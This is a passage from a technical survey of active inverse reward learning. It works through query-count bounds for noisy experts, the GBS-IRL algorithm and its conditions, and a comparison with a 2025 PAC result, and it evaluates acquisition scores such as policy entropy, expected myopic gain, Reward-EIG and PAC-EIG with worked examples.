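Suppose x really is better. The log-odds then rise by 1 with probability 0.731 and fall by 1 with probability 0.269, so they rise by 0.462 per query on average. With δ = 0.05, the learner stops when they reach 3 or −3, because the posterior probability of error is then 1/(1 + e³) ≈ 0.047. It stops at 3 with probability 0.953 and at −3 with probability 0.047, so the log-odds at the stop average 3 × (0.953 − 0.047) ≈ 2.715. By Wald's identity, this average equals the mean step times the expected number of steps, which gives

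E[N] = 2.715 / 0.462 ≈ 5.9

No learner can meet the Bayesian PAC criterion with fewer queries on average here, because a lead of two leaves an error probability of 0.119. The same calculation works for other values of δ.

| Failure probability δ | Lead at which the learner stops | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 5.9 |
| 0.005 | 6 | 12.9 |
| 0.0005 | 8 | 17.3 |
| 0.000001 | 14 | 30.3 |

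Making δ ten times smaller adds about ln 10 / 0.462 ≈ 5 queries, ignoring the rounding of the lead to a whole number, but multiplies the 1/δ bound by ten.

For more than two candidates, *Low Complexity Sequential Search with Size-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2020) uses the average of the candidates' log-odds, weighted by their current probabilities. The expected increase in this average from one query is called the extrinsic Jensen–Shannon divergence. To calculate it, we take the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers that one candidate predicts and those that the remaining candidates predict together, then average over candidates. In the two-action example, the expected increase is 0.462 nats at every lead, while the expected information gain shrinks as the lead grows.

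With M equally likely candidates, the average log-odds start at −ln(M − 1) and must reach roughly ln(1/δ). If there is always a query that raises them by at least a fixed amount, the number of queries needed is about (ln M + ln(1/δ)) divided by that amount. The hard part is showing that such a query always exists.

### Generalised binary search with a noisy expert

Melo and Lopes built their 2013 algorithm, GBS-IRL, on generalised binary search, which *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) describes as a greedy method for finding one rule among many. It asks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, then discards those that the answer contradicts. Nowak studies this method, which looks only one question ahead, because computing the best sequence of questions is NP-complete.

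If the expert makes mistakes, one wrong answer can make the learner discard the true rule. The learner could repeat every question and take the majority answer, but Nowak's bound for this approach has an extra logarithmic factor. The alternative is to keep every candidate and change only its weight. Melo and Lopes extend this approach to experts with more than two actions. In the basic version, every candidate reward has exactly one best action in each state, and the algorithm works as follows:

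1. Draw a finite set of rewards from the prior. Solve each one to get a rule that names the best action in every state. Call the set of different rules H.
2. Put two states in the same group if no rule distinguishes between them.
3. In each group, add up the probability of the rules that favour each action. If the leading action has probability P, the group's vote is 2P − 1.
4. Query the group with the lowest vote, where opinion is most divided. There is one exception. If two groups have different leading actions, only one rule treats them differently, and both votes are above the lowest, query one of the two at random.
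5. Multiply the weight of every rule that predicted the expert's answer by ĝ and the weight of every other rule by b̂. Rescale the weights to add up to 1, and return to step 3.

At any point, the algorithm can return the rule with the highest weight. The learner assumes that the expert takes the best action with probability ĝ and each wrong action with probability b̂. The true probabilities are g and b. The theorem requires b̂ to be larger than b in every state, so the learner must treat the expert as less reliable than it is.

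The proof needs this overestimate because it tracks the odds against the true rule, rather than their logarithm. In the two-action example with the correct error rate, an answer divides these odds by e with probability 0.731 and multiplies them by e with probability 0.269. The odds usually fall, but rare runs of wrong answers raise them enough to keep their average constant, since 0.731/e + 0.269e = 1. If the learner instead assumes an error rate of 0.378, each answer changes the odds by a factor of only √e, and their average falls to 0.887 of its previous value with every query.

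In general, the average odds after t queries are at most their initial value times (1 − λ)^t. The learner can return the wrong rule only if the odds against the true one are at least 1. By Markov's inequality, and with a uniform prior,

P(wrong rule after t queries) ≤ |H| (1 − λ)^t

so the learner finds the true rule with probability at least 1 − δ if

t ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / λ

If the prior is not uniform, the prior odds against the true rule take the place of |H|.

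### What determines the rate

The rate λ is κ times the smaller of (1 − c*)/2 and 1/4. The first factor, κ, depends on the expert's errors and on what the learner assumes about them:

κ = (ĝ − b̂)(g/ĝ − b/b̂)

If the expert's reliability varies between states, κ is the smallest value across all states. When the learner's assumed error rate is exactly right, κ is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

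The coherence parameter c* describes how well the available questions can separate the rules. For each action, it uses the state weights that minimize the largest weighted share of states in which any rule takes that action. If q is the largest of these minimized shares across all actions, then c* = 2q − 1. If one rule takes the same action in every state, that action's share is 1 under any weights, so c* = 1 and λ = 0.

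The theorem also has a neighbourliness condition, which requires a chain of 1-neighbours between any two groups of states. Two groups are 1-neighbours if exactly one rule takes different actions in them. If every group's vote is decisive but the leading action is not the same everywhere, the leading action must change between two 1-neighbours somewhere along a chain. Only one rule takes different actions in those two groups. If that rule is wrong, the expert will contradict the leading action in at least one of them, so querying one of the two at random has a good chance of exposing the error.

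Suppose an agent moves along a line of 1,001 positions towards an unknown peak. The 1,000 equally likely candidates differ in where the best direction switches from right to left. Adjacent positions are 1-neighbours because only one candidate switches direction between them. Under every candidate, the best direction is right at one end and left at the other, so putting half the weight on each end shows that c* is at most 0. The smaller of (1 − c*)/2 and 1/4 is then 1/4.

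If the expert errs in one answer out of ten and the learner assumes one in four, then κ = (0.75 − 0.25)(0.9/0.75 − 0.1/0.25) = 0.4 and λ = 0.1. For δ = 0.05, the bound is ln(20,000)/0.1, or 100 queries after rounding up. This is the smallest bound the theorem gives for this expert at this δ. An assumed error rate of 0.11 gives 498 queries, and 0.40 gives 159.

The bound is well above what the learner needs. Binary search finds the switch in 10 questions if every answer is correct. If the learner asks each question seven times and follows the majority, it finds the right candidate with probability 0.97 after 70 queries. The Fano lower bound for this problem is about 17. Repeating questions compares less well when there are many more candidates, because each question must then be repeated more times.

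Step 4 of the algorithm also needs a small correction. On the line, the leading action changes between two adjacent positions, one of which always has the lowest vote. The exception requires both votes to be above the lowest, so it never applies. The proof then assumes that the lowest vote is below c*, which is false once a single candidate has most of the probability. If the exception includes pairs whose votes equal the lowest, the proof works and the bound of 100 holds.

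Neighbourliness alone does not guarantee a fast search. In the earlier example, 100 candidates each turn left in a different state and right everywhere else. If we add one state where they all turn right, it is a 1-neighbour of every other state, so the problem is neighbourly. But c* is 0.98 and λ is only κ/100. With the same expert and learner as in the line example, the bound is about 1,900 queries, even though there are only a tenth as many candidates.

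The theorem does not apply to the delivery cart. Two of the four candidates turn different ways at the two junctions, so the junctions are not 1-neighbours, and one candidate turns left at both, so c* = 1. Melo and Lopes note that the neighbourliness condition fails whenever the candidates include every possible policy. They expect active questioning to save very few queries in that case, as Lopes and colleagues found in their grid of unrelated cells.

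Nowak's bound for an expert who makes no mistakes allows up to k rules to differ between neighbours. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) points out that this bound grows in proportion to k log n for n candidates. It gives several examples where k is at least of order √n, which makes the analysis very loose.

Melo and Lopes give two further versions of their algorithm for problems that break the assumptions. One always queries the most divided group, and has a similar bound only while some vote is at or below c*. The other allows several best actions in a state. It looks for one good action per state instead of the complete rule, and stops once every state has an action whose vote exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the rules that favour the action must have a total probability above 0.95.

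### Experiments with 500 candidates

Melo and Lopes tested GBS-IRL in simulation, using 500 candidate rewards that always included the true one. For each problem, they averaged results over 200 trials of 100 queries each. The prior favoured sparse rewards, so a wrong candidate could start with more probability than the true one. The expert took a best action with probability 0.9.

They compared GBS-IRL with two other active methods. Imitation query-by-committee queries the expert in the state where the candidates' votes have the highest entropy, and expected myopic gain queries the state with the largest expected information gain. In random worlds with 10 states and 5 or 10 actions, all three learned at a similar pace at first, then GBS-IRL did slightly better. Expected myopic gain took many times as much computation, so they left it out of the larger tests. In random worlds with 50 or 100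 states, query-by-committee lost more accuracy than GBS-IRL when the number of actions rose from 5 to 10.

The three largest tests had more structure:

| World | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with two puddles to avoid | 400 | 4 |
| Nine rooms, some of them traps | 900 | 4 |
| Driving among slower cars | 16,875 | 5 |

GBS-IRL identified the correct candidate after about 10 queries in the driving world and about 20 in the world with traps, although the driving world has nearly 19 times as many states. Melo and Lopes suggest that the world with traps was harder because only the goal gave a reward, which made many candidates lead to similar policies in large parts of the world. Identifying one of 500 equally likely candidates takes at least ln 500 / ln 5 ≈ 3.9 answers, even from a perfect expert with five actions, so 10 noisy answers is close to the minimum.

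These results do not test the theorem, because the learner used the expert's exact error rate, for which κ = 0, and the worlds had states with several best actions. The list of candidates also made the task easier. A world with 16,875 states and five actions has an enormous number of possible policies, but the learner had to consider at most 500, which were guaranteed to include a correct one.

In a further test on a 19 × 10 grid, the learner could ask for the reward in a state instead of the best action. When only the goal gave a reward, the learner improved slowly, though choosing its questions helped somewhat compared with asking at random. When Melo and Lopes replaced the reward with a shaped version that spreads information over the grid, the learner converged very quickly even with random questions.

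### Which result came first

The 2013 theorem contradicts the claim by Bajgar and colleagues that all earlier theory assumed a perfect expert. It also means that their guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning with noisy demonstrations is not the first, although they describe it as the first. They cite the 2009 paper by Lopes and colleagues but not the 2013 one, so they may have missed it. Melo and Lopes's claim to be first is consistent with the history that Bajgar and colleagues give, in which the earliest theoretical result dates from 2021.

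The newer theorem still proves something that the older one does not.

| | Melo and Lopes (2013) | Bajgar and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The best action in every state | Total regret of at most ε |
| Expert | All wrong actions in a state equally likely | Boltzmann-rational with known β |
| Candidates | A finite set that contains the true rule | Any prior over rewards |
| Other conditions | 1-neighbours and c* < 1 | None on how the candidates relate |
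| What δ limits | Chance of bad data, for any true rule in the set | Posterior probability of large regret |
| What the bound counts | Queries fixed in advance | Expected queries until the learner stops |
| Growth as δ shrinks | ln(1/δ) | 1/δ |

Bajgar and colleagues can therefore claim that theirs is the first of these bounds to apply to regret and the first to cover Boltzmann-rational experts in general. With only two actions, the older theorem already covers some of these experts, because each state has a single wrong action and the expert's error rate may vary between states as long as b̂ always exceeds it. Such a b̂ can be chosen if the two actions' values always differ by at least a known minimum.

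It also matters whether a bound counts a fixed number of queries or an average. In the two-action example, a learner that fixes the number of queries in advance needs 11 answers to bring the error of a majority vote below 0.05, while one that can stop early needs 5.9 on average.

The bounds also differ in size. Suppose the expert on the line of 1,001 positions is Boltzmann-rational and β × gap is ln 9 at every position, so it still errs once in ten answers. If β(1 − γ)ε is also ln 9, the 1/δ formula gives about 890 million queries, while the older theorem gives 100. The first number is so large partly because the formula holds for any prior and does not use the fact that an answer at one position rules out candidates elsewhere.

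### A search phase and a confirmation phase

The general theory of active hypothesis testing treats the number of candidates and the failure probability separately. Chernoff's method, the earliest, chooses the measurement at each step that best separates the most likely hypothesis from the others. For a fixed set of hypotheses, the number of measurements it needs approaches the optimum as the permitted error shrinks. But it can waste many measurements at the start, when the leading hypothesis is barely more likely than the rest. Naghshvar and Javidi illustrate this with a noisy search for a target among M locations. Chernoff's method inspects the most likely location each time, but inspecting half of the locations at once would be faster at the start.

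Burnashev solved this problem for a sender and receiver who use a noisy channel with feedback. His scheme first narrows down the messages at close to the channel's capacity, and then uses repeated signals to confirm the leading one. The expected number of transmissions is approximately

E[N] ≈ ln M / C + ln(1/δ) / D

Here C is the capacity, the most information one transmission can give on average, and D is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions of two signals.

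Naghshvar and Javidi extend the approach to a decision maker who has no cooperative sender. Their method starts with a mix of measurements that separate each hypothesis from the others. Once the probability of one hypothesis exceeds a threshold of more than 1/2, the method switches to measurements that test that hypothesis, and it switches back if the probability falls below the threshold. Their upper and lower bounds are each the sum of two ratios, an entropy over an information rate and a logarithm of the penalty for error over a divergence. The rates in the two bounds generally differ, but they match for noisy search when the chance of a wrong reading does not depend on how many locations are inspected at once.

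On the line with 1,000 candidates, each answer gives at most ln 2 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.368 nats, so the search phase takes about ln 1000 / 0.368 ≈ 18.8 queries. A question that separates two candidates has a divergence of 0.8 ln 9 ≈ 1.758 nats. To confirm a candidate, the learner must rule out its neighbours on both sides, and each neighbour needs a question at a different position. The learner gathers evidence against each neighbour at half that rate, so confirmation takes about ln(1/δ)/0.879 queries.

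| Failure probability | Search | Confirmation | Approximate total | Bound from the 2013 theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18.8 | 3.4 | 22 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 18.8 | 7.9 | 27 | 139 |
| 0.000001 | 18.8 | 15.7 | 34 | 208 |

The approximate totals leave out smaller terms, so they are estimates rather than guarantees. The 2013 theorem uses the same rate λ for both logarithms, so its bound does not reflect the faster progress possible during confirmation.

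Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri (2013), in *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning*, apply this theory to the problem Nowak studied. Their learner always asks the question with the largest extrinsic Jensen–Shannon divergence and stops when one candidate has probability at least 1 − δ. Their bound has separate rates for ln M and ln(1/δ), and they show that generalised binary search and its noisy variants are not optimal in general. For three classes of problem, including thresholds on a line like the one above, their bounds are better than Nowak's when there are many candidates and δ is small. Their learner also did better in simulations of moderate size.

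In that model, the expert's errors depend only on which answer is correct. This excludes a Boltzmann-rational expert, whose errors also depend on how much better the correct action is. Naghshvar and Javidi let each hypothesis predict its own distribution of answers to each question, so their theory covers a Boltzmann-rational expert when the list of candidate rewards is finite. They assume that no single answer is conclusive and that, for any two hypotheses, some question can separate them. Because of the second assumption, the learner has to merge rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

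### Near-optimal policies

All these logarithmic bounds are for finding the true candidate exactly. A learner that only needs regret of at most ε could also aim for the exact candidate, but it could then use most of its queries to distinguish near-ties, as happens in best-arm identification.

Suppose β × gap is 0.01 in the two-action example instead of 1. The log-odds then rise by only 0.00005 per query on average, and reaching 95% confidence takes about 53,000 queries. If the gap is smaller than ε, the learner did not need to ask anything. The same problem arises for GBS-IRL with a Boltzmann-rational expert. When two actions are nearly tied, the expert errs almost half the time, so b̂ must be close to 1/2 and κ is close to zero. Melo and Lopes's theorem therefore gives a useful bound only if the expert errs much less often than random choice would, even when one action is only slightly better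 than the other.

If the learner instead groups the rewards by which policy is good enough for them, the groups overlap, because one reward can have several acceptable policies. There is then no single correct group whose log-odds can rise. The answers are also not independent given the group. If the learner knows only that x is better than y, the gap could be 0.1 or 5, so each answer changes what the learner should expect from the next one.

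Bajgar and colleagues already prove part of what a better proof would need, which is that the expert behaves differently when the apprentice's action is correct than when it is a serious error, by a minimum amount that does not depend on δ. In the two-action example, the divergence is at least 0.05 nats. The factor 1/δ appears only because their proof multiplies by the small probability of a serious error, a step that a proof based on log-odds would avoid.

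Such a proof would still have to handle approximately correct actions, which the expert's answers may not distinguish from either of the other cases. It would also have to track errors in many states while the apprentice policy changes, and show that some query raises a suitable measure of log-odds by a fixed amount whenever the policy is not yet good enough. That would give a bound for near-optimal policies that combines the entropy of the prior with ln(1/δ), which neither the 2013 theorem nor the 2025 one provides.

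## Choosing the next query

The upper bounds hold only if the learner keeps choosing informative queries. After each answer, the learner scores every possible query with an acquisition function and asks the one with the highest score. Researchers disagree about what the score should measure, and every proposal so far selects a poor query in at least one problem.

### Uncertainty about the expert's behaviour

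Lopes and colleagues score a state by how uncertain the learner is about the expert's policy there. Each reward in the posterior implies a probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The learner divides the range from 0 to 1 into K bins and works out μ(k), the posterior probability that this number falls in bin k. The score is the entropy of the bins, averaged over actions:

score(s) = −(1/|A|) Σ μ(k) ln μ(k), summed over bins k and actions a

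Uncertainty about the reward would not serve this purpose, because a posterior over whole reward functions does not single out any one state.

Bajgar and colleagues object that this score can be high where the learner already knows the best action. In state A of their example, the first action gives a reward of 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the second gives 1. In state B, each of two actions independently gives 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. Only an answer in state B could improve the apprentice policy, but with β = 2, state A scores 1.0 bits and state B scores 0.860, so the learner asks about state A.

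These scores are calculated with every distinct action probability as a separate outcome, which is not what Lopes and colleagues proposed. The expert takes the first action in state A with probability 0.99966 or 0.999994. With ten bins, as Bajgar and colleagues use in their experiments, both values fall in the same bin, so state A scores zero and the learner correctly queries state B. Reproducing the published scores would take about 3,000 bins.

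The objection still holds with different numbers. Suppose the first action in state A gives a reward of 1.1 or 3 instead of 5 or 7. The expert then takes it with probability 0.55 or 0.98, and ten bins are enough to give state A a score of 1.0 again, even though the first action is still certain to be best.

Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a score for whole trajectories in 2023. As Bajgar and colleagues describe it, the learner predicts the expert's next action by averaging over the posterior, then adds up the entropy of these predictions along the trajectory:

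score(s₀) = E[Σ H(a | s_t, D)], summed over the states s_t of a trajectory that starts in s₀

This entropy includes the expert's own randomness, which no answer can remove. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that has a "jail" in one corner, a state that the agent can never leave and where all five actions have the same effect. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses among equal actions at random, so each step in jail adds ln 5 ≈ 1.609 nats, the most that five actions allow. A ten-step trajectory there scores 16.1, and no other starting state can score higher. The learner's model already includes this equivalence, so the expert's answer does not change the posterior or the scores, and the learner keeps requesting trajectories from the jail indefinitely.

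The same problem is common in less extreme cases than the jail. A state where the learner knows that three actions are equally good and the rest are terrible scores about ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A state with only two plausible actions scores at most about ln 2 ≈ 0.69, even if the learner has no idea which is better.

### Scores based on lost reward

Brown and colleagues ask about the state from which the apprentice policy might lose the most:

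score(s) = VaR_α(V*(s) − V^π(s) | D)

The apprentice policy π is the optimal policy for the most probable reward. To estimate the score, the learner draws rewards from the posterior, computes the loss from each state under each reward, sorts the losses and takes the quantile. In an 8 × 8 grid where the expert critiqued trajectories, choosing a query this way took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 866 seconds for Cui and Niekum's information-gain method.

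Unlike policy entropy, value at risk isn't affected by uncertainty that the agent can do nothing about. In one of Brown and colleagues' grids, the learner doesn't know the reward for each cell colour, and an agent that starts on the far right has to cross a blue cell whatever it does. After one question on that side, policy entropy leads the learner to ask another question beside a blue cell, while value at risk leads it to ask beside a yellow one.

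The weakness is that the loss from a state includes mistakes the agent makes later. Bajgar and colleagues describe an example with two states in a row. In the first state, one action gives +2 and the other −2. Both lead to the second state, where one action gives +10 and the other −10, and then the run ends. The learner doesn't know which action is which in either state. They calculate values at risk of 2 + 10γ for the first state and 10 for the second. These figures are for an agent that picks between the two actions at random with equal probability. An agent that commits to one action can lose twice as much, or 4 + 20γ from the first state and 20 from the second. In both cases, the learner asks about the first state whenever γ is above 0.8.

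With γ = 0.9 and a perfect expert, the scores and their effects are as follows. Each state is equally likely to be the starting state, and the expected regret before any question is 10.5. (The paper gives this as 6 + 10γ, but its terms add up to 6 + 5γ.)

| Query | Value at risk | Immediate regret if wrong | Expected regret after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 22 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Second state | 20 | 20 | 1 |

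From the first state onward, most of the agent's potential loss would occur in the second state. Bajgar and colleagues note that replacing the regret in the score with immediate regret would fix this, and they still consider the method a strong option. The flaw also does little harm here, because once the expert has answered in the first state, its value at risk falls to 18 and the learner moves on to the second. The order matters only if the tolerance is loose enough for the learner to skip the first state.

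Instead of looking for the largest possible loss, the learner can estimate how much an answer would improve its policy. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, call this the expected myopic gain:

score(q) = Σ P(o | D) [V(π after o) − V(π before o)], summed over possible answers o

Both values are for an agent in its current state, under the mean reward after answer o. No other score can do better when the learner has only one question left. The score also depends on the discount factor γ. When γ is low, the useful questions are about states near the agent, and when γ is very close to 1, they are about the region where the agent will eventually settle.

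Cohn and colleagues found that expected myopic gain took about 200 times as long to compute as policy entropy, because the learner has to plan a new policy for every possible answer. They therefore also tried a hybrid, in which the learner uses policy entropy to shortlist queries from 16 random ones, then uses expected myopic gain to choose from the shortlist.

"Myopic" means that the score looks only one answer ahead, and with an imperfect expert this can stop the learning. The delivery cart shows how, with β = ln 4:

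| Answers so far | Gain from asking at junction 1 | Gain from asking at junction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| One "left" at junction 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| One "left" at each junction | 0 | 0 |

After one "left" at junction 1, another "left" would confirm the apprentice's choice, while a "right" would make the two turns equally good. Neither answer gives the apprentice a reason to switch, so the query scores zero. Once each junction has one answer, every query scores zero, although the policy still has a 36% chance of containing a wrong turn. Two more queries at junction 1 would together score 0.096, because two "right" answers in a row would change the decision.

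### Information about the reward

Expected information gain avoids this dead end, because an answer can be informative without changing the decision. For a learner that wants the reward itself, Bajgar and colleagues propose Reward-EIG, the mutual information between the expert's trajectory τ and the reward:

score(s₀) = I(τ; r | s₀, D) = E[ln p(τ | r, s₀) − ln p(τ | s₀, D)]

The jail scores zero because its trajectories are equally likely under every reward. For an apprentice, though, Reward-EIG has the same fault as policy entropy. In the revised example with states A and B, an answer in state A gives 0.155 nats of information about the reward and an answer in state B gives only 0.059, so the learner queries state A, where it already knows what to do.

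Lindner and colleagues direct the information towards the choice between policies. They considered maximising information about which policy is optimal, but a learner cannot track a distribution over all policies, and it doesn't matter which of two policies is better if their returns are almost equal. Their method, information directed reward learning, instead works with a small set of candidate policies. To get each candidate, the learner draws a reward from the posterior and finds an optimal policy for it, a procedure known as Thompson sampling. It then chooses the query in two steps, where G(π) is the expected return of policy π:

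1. Find the two candidates π₁ and π₂ whose difference in return is most uncertain, meaning that H(G(π₁) − G(π₂) | D) is largest.
2. Ask the query q with the largest I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q | D).

If the learner's beliefs about the reward are Gaussian, both steps reduce to comparing variances. In the food-gathering robot example, both routes pass the cherry, so the difference in their rewards is the value of the apple minus that of the corn. If the learner's beliefs about the three values are independent, with variances of 9 for the cherry, 4 for the apple and 1 for the corn, this difference has a variance of 5. An exact rating of the apple would lower it to 1, a rating of the corn would lower it to 4, and a rating of the cherry would leave it at 5. The learner therefore asks about the apple, while a learner that wanted to reduce its uncertainty about the reward would start with the cherry.

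The first step can pick the wrong pair because the size of a difference can be very uncertain even when its sign is nearly certain. Suppose three policies have independent Gaussian returns. The first two each have a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, and the third has a mean of 0 and a variance of 23. The difference between the third and either of the others has a variance of 25, compared with 4 for the difference between the first two, so the learner investigates the third policy. But the expected regret from choosing the first policy over the third is only 0.04, compared with 0.80 from choosing it over the second.

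Thompson sampling makes this mistake rare, since it would draw the third policy only about once in 70 tries. But Lindner and colleagues save computation by updating the candidate policies only at intervals, so a policy can stay in the set after the answers have made it implausible. They also warn that the method learns what matters in one environment, so the learned reward may not work well in another.

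### Information about regret

An apprentice aims for low regret, but scoring queries by how much information they give about that regret works poorly. In the earlier example from Bajgar and colleagues, the apprentice takes a safe action worth 0 because it can't tell which of two other options is worth +50 and which is worth −100. Its regret is certain to be 50, so every query scores zero, even one that would identify the better option.

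One answer would still help a great deal. With β = 0.02, the expert picks the good option with probability 0.705, the safe action with probability 0.260 and the bad option with probability 0.035. An answer gives an average of 0.372 nats of information about which option is good. If the expert picks one of the two options rather than the safe action, which happens about three times in four, the learner becomes 95% sure that this option is the good one, and the expected return of taking it is about 42.9.

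In this example, the flaw depends on the apprentice playing safe. If it took the action most likely to be optimal, as it does in the analysis of PAC-EIG, its regret would be 0 or 150 and an answer would be informative. But a similar problem can arise with that apprentice. For example, there might be three separate starting states, all equally likely, where left is best in two and right is best in the third. The apprentice has no information about which is which, and a wrong choice loses 3. Left is more likely to be best in each state, so the apprentice always goes left and makes a mistake in exactly one state. Its average regret is therefore certain to be 1, and no query can give information about it, yet a perfect expert's answer in one state gives 0.637 nats about where the mistake is.

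PAC-EIG solves both problems by tracking errors separately in each state:

score(s₀) = I(τ; E | s₀, D)

E is the collection of statuses (correct, approximately correct or not correct) from the proof of the upper bound. If a loss of 1 counts as a serious error, the three information and uncertainty scores in the revised example compare as follows.

| Score | State A (best action known) | State B (best action unknown) |
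|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy with ten bins (bits) | 1.0 | 0.860 |
| Reward-EIG (nats) | 0.155 | 0.059 |
| PAC-EIG (nats) | 0 | 0.032 |

PAC-EIG has its own flaw. Its score counts information about whether an action is correct or only approximately correct, even though the learner could accept either. With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, any loss below 0.05 is acceptable. Suppose that in one state two actions differ by 0.04 and the learner doesn't know which is better, while in another state the apprentice has a 10% chance of losing 1. If β is 100, an answer gives 0.603 nats in the first state and 0.325 in the second, so the learner asks about the first state first, although both actions there are acceptable. It then moves on, because it soon has nothing left to learn about that state.

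The score also does not depend on how far a loss exceeds the threshold. In the example with rewards of ±2 and ±10, a learner with a small ε and a perfect expert would score the two states equally. With an imperfect expert, the second state scores higher, but only because the expert makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

### Computing PAC-EIG from posterior samples

Minimising expected regret directly would require a new posterior, a new policy and a new evaluation for every possible reward and trajectory. Bajgar and colleagues consider this too expensive. PAC-EIG needs only one set of samples from the current posterior:

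1. Draw M samples of the optimal values Q*, and let the apprentice take the action that is optimal in the most samples.
2. Work out the statuses E under each sample, and group the samples that have the same statuses.
3. For each sample, simulate a trajectory τ by an expert who acts on those values, starting from the state under consideration.
4. Compare how probable each trajectory is within its sample's group and across all samples:

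score(s₀) ≈ (1/M) Σ [ln p(τᵢ | Eᵢ, s₀) − ln p(τᵢ | s₀)], summed over samples i

The world's transition probabilities appear in both terms and cancel. For a query about a single action, the learner can sum over the possible answers instead of simulating them.

After the expert answers "left" once at junction 1, ten samples could represent the cart's posterior exactly. Left would be the good turn at both junctions in four samples, and left then right would be the good turns in another four. The other two combinations would have one sample each. The apprentice turns left at both junctions. Averaged over the samples, the expert would turn left at junction 1 with probability 0.68, and another answer there would give 0.126 nats of information. An answer at junction 2 would give 0.193 nats because the learner has no evidence there yet, so the learner asks about junction 2 next.

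Drawing the samples takes most of the time. In Bajgar and colleagues' grids, it took between five seconds and five minutes per query, while computing any of the scores took negligible time.

The paper calculates a trajectory's probability within a group by averaging each action's probability over the group and multiplying the averages. This assumes that the expert's actions are independent once the statuses are fixed, but samples in the same group can still differ in how much better one action is than another. If β is 1 and this gap is equally likely to be 0.1 or 5, the expert picks the better action twice in a row with probability 0.631, while multiplying the averages gives 0.576. The learner can avoid this error by multiplying the action probabilities within each sample and then averaging the products over the group.

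The groups may also be too small. The 10 × 10 grid has five actions per state, so there are 400 statuses, and the learner kept about 500 samples. If every sample has its own combination of statuses, each group contains one sample, and the formula gives the same score as Reward-EIG. This may partly explain why Bajgar and colleagues found that plain PAC-EIG performed about as well as Reward-EIG in that grid.

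For queries about single actions, a simple remedy is to use only the statuses in the state being considered. With five actions, there are at most 81 combinations of statuses, so many samples share the same combination. The upper bound on the number of queries still holds because its proof uses the information about a single status in the queried state.

### Weighting states by visits

PAC-EIG treats an error in a state that the agent rarely reaches like any other. Bajgar and colleagues therefore also define a weighted version, νPAC-EIG, based on the discounted number of times that the apprentice expects to visit each state:

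ν(s) = Σ γ^t P(S_t = s), summed over time steps t

The total regret of the policy equals the sum over states of ν(s) R*(s), where R*(s) is the immediate regret. For the cart, ν is 1 at junction 1 and 0.9 at junction 2, which gives losses of 1 and 0.9. The weighted version multiplies each immediate regret by ν(s) before assigning its status. A state that the apprentice never visits then has no uncertain statuses, but the learner may still ask about it if the answer would reveal something about states the apprentice does visit.

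Bajgar and colleagues keep the threshold at (1 − γ)ε, which weakens the link to the PAC criterion. Without weights, immediate regrets below the threshold in every state guarantee a total below ε, because the visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). Weighted regrets can all be below the threshold and still add up to more than ε. If γ = 0.9 and the agent divides its time equally among 100 states, each has a weight of 0.1. An immediate regret just below ε in every state would pass the test, although the total regret would be almost 10ε. A threshold of ε/|S| would restore the guarantee, but the learner would have to distinguish smaller differences.

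### How far greedy choice falls short

All of these methods are greedy, in that they choose the best next question without planning the ones after it. Cohn and colleagues call full planning intractable. With 100 states and five actions, there are 125 million possible sequences of just three questions and answers.

How many extra questions a greedy learner asks depends on the score it uses. In the earlier example, each of the 100 candidates turns left in a different state and right everywhere else. Suppose we add seven states that the agent never visits, where the expert's turns encode the candidate's number in binary. With a perfect expert, seven questions in these extra states identify the candidate. A learner using Reward-EIG asks them, because the first gives up to 0.693 nats, while a question in one of the original states gives 0.056. Expected myopic gain scores the extra states at zero,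 because turning right everywhere is still best after any one of those answers. A learner using it therefore goes through the original states one by one and needs about 50 questions.

Information gain can also be short-sighted when it is measured on only part of what the learner doesn't know. Suppose the good turn at a third junction is left if the first two junctions have the same good side, and right otherwise. The expert can't answer questions about the third junction. An answer about just one of the first two gives no information about the third, but answers about both determine it. The theorem for PAC-EIG avoids this problem by assuming that the learner can ask about any state, including the one where the error lies.

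Golovin and Krause identified conditions under which greedy choice is provably close to the best plan. Let Δ(q | D) be the average progress from asking q after answers D, on some measure of progress. The measure must satisfy two conditions:

- Δ(q | D) is never negative.
- Δ(q | D′) ≤ Δ(q | D) whenever D′ contains all the answers in D and possibly more.

The second condition, adaptive submodularity, means that a question never becomes more valuable as answers accumulate. If both conditions hold, k greedy questions achieve on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the progress of the best plan with k questions. This is because each question in the best plan can add at most as much as the best question available now, so the next greedy question closes on average at least 1/k of the remaining gap to that plan's progress. After k questions, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left,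 which is less than 1/e. With 3k questions, the greedy learner reaches at least 95% of the plan's progress.

The total probability of the candidates that a perfect expert's answers have ruled out is one measure that qualifies. If there are two actions, and the remaining candidates predicting them have total probabilities a and b, the next answer rules out 2ab/(a + b) on average. This average never rises as a and b shrink. Generalised binary search chooses the question with the highest average.

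Expected information gain does not meet the condition, because a question's expected gain can rise after earlier answers. Among the 100 candidates, a question in one of the original states gives 0.056 nats at first but 0.693 once only two candidates remain. The two-action example with an imperfect expert and β × gap = 1 also breaks the condition, because the next answer yields 0.088 nats at a lead of one and 0.111 after a contradicting answer. The 63% guarantee therefore doesn't cover a learner that uses Reward-EIG or PAC-EIG and adapts its questions to the answers.

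Reward-EIG has a weaker guarantee if the learner must choose all its questions in advance. The information that each new question adds to a list is H(answer | earlier answers) − H(answer | reward). The first term can't rise on average as the list grows. The second doesn't depend on the list, because the expert's answers are independent once the reward is fixed. A list built greedily therefore contains at least 63% as much information about the reward as the best list of the same length, even with a Boltzmann-rational expert. This argument fails for PAC-EIG because fixing the statuses doesn't make the answers independent.

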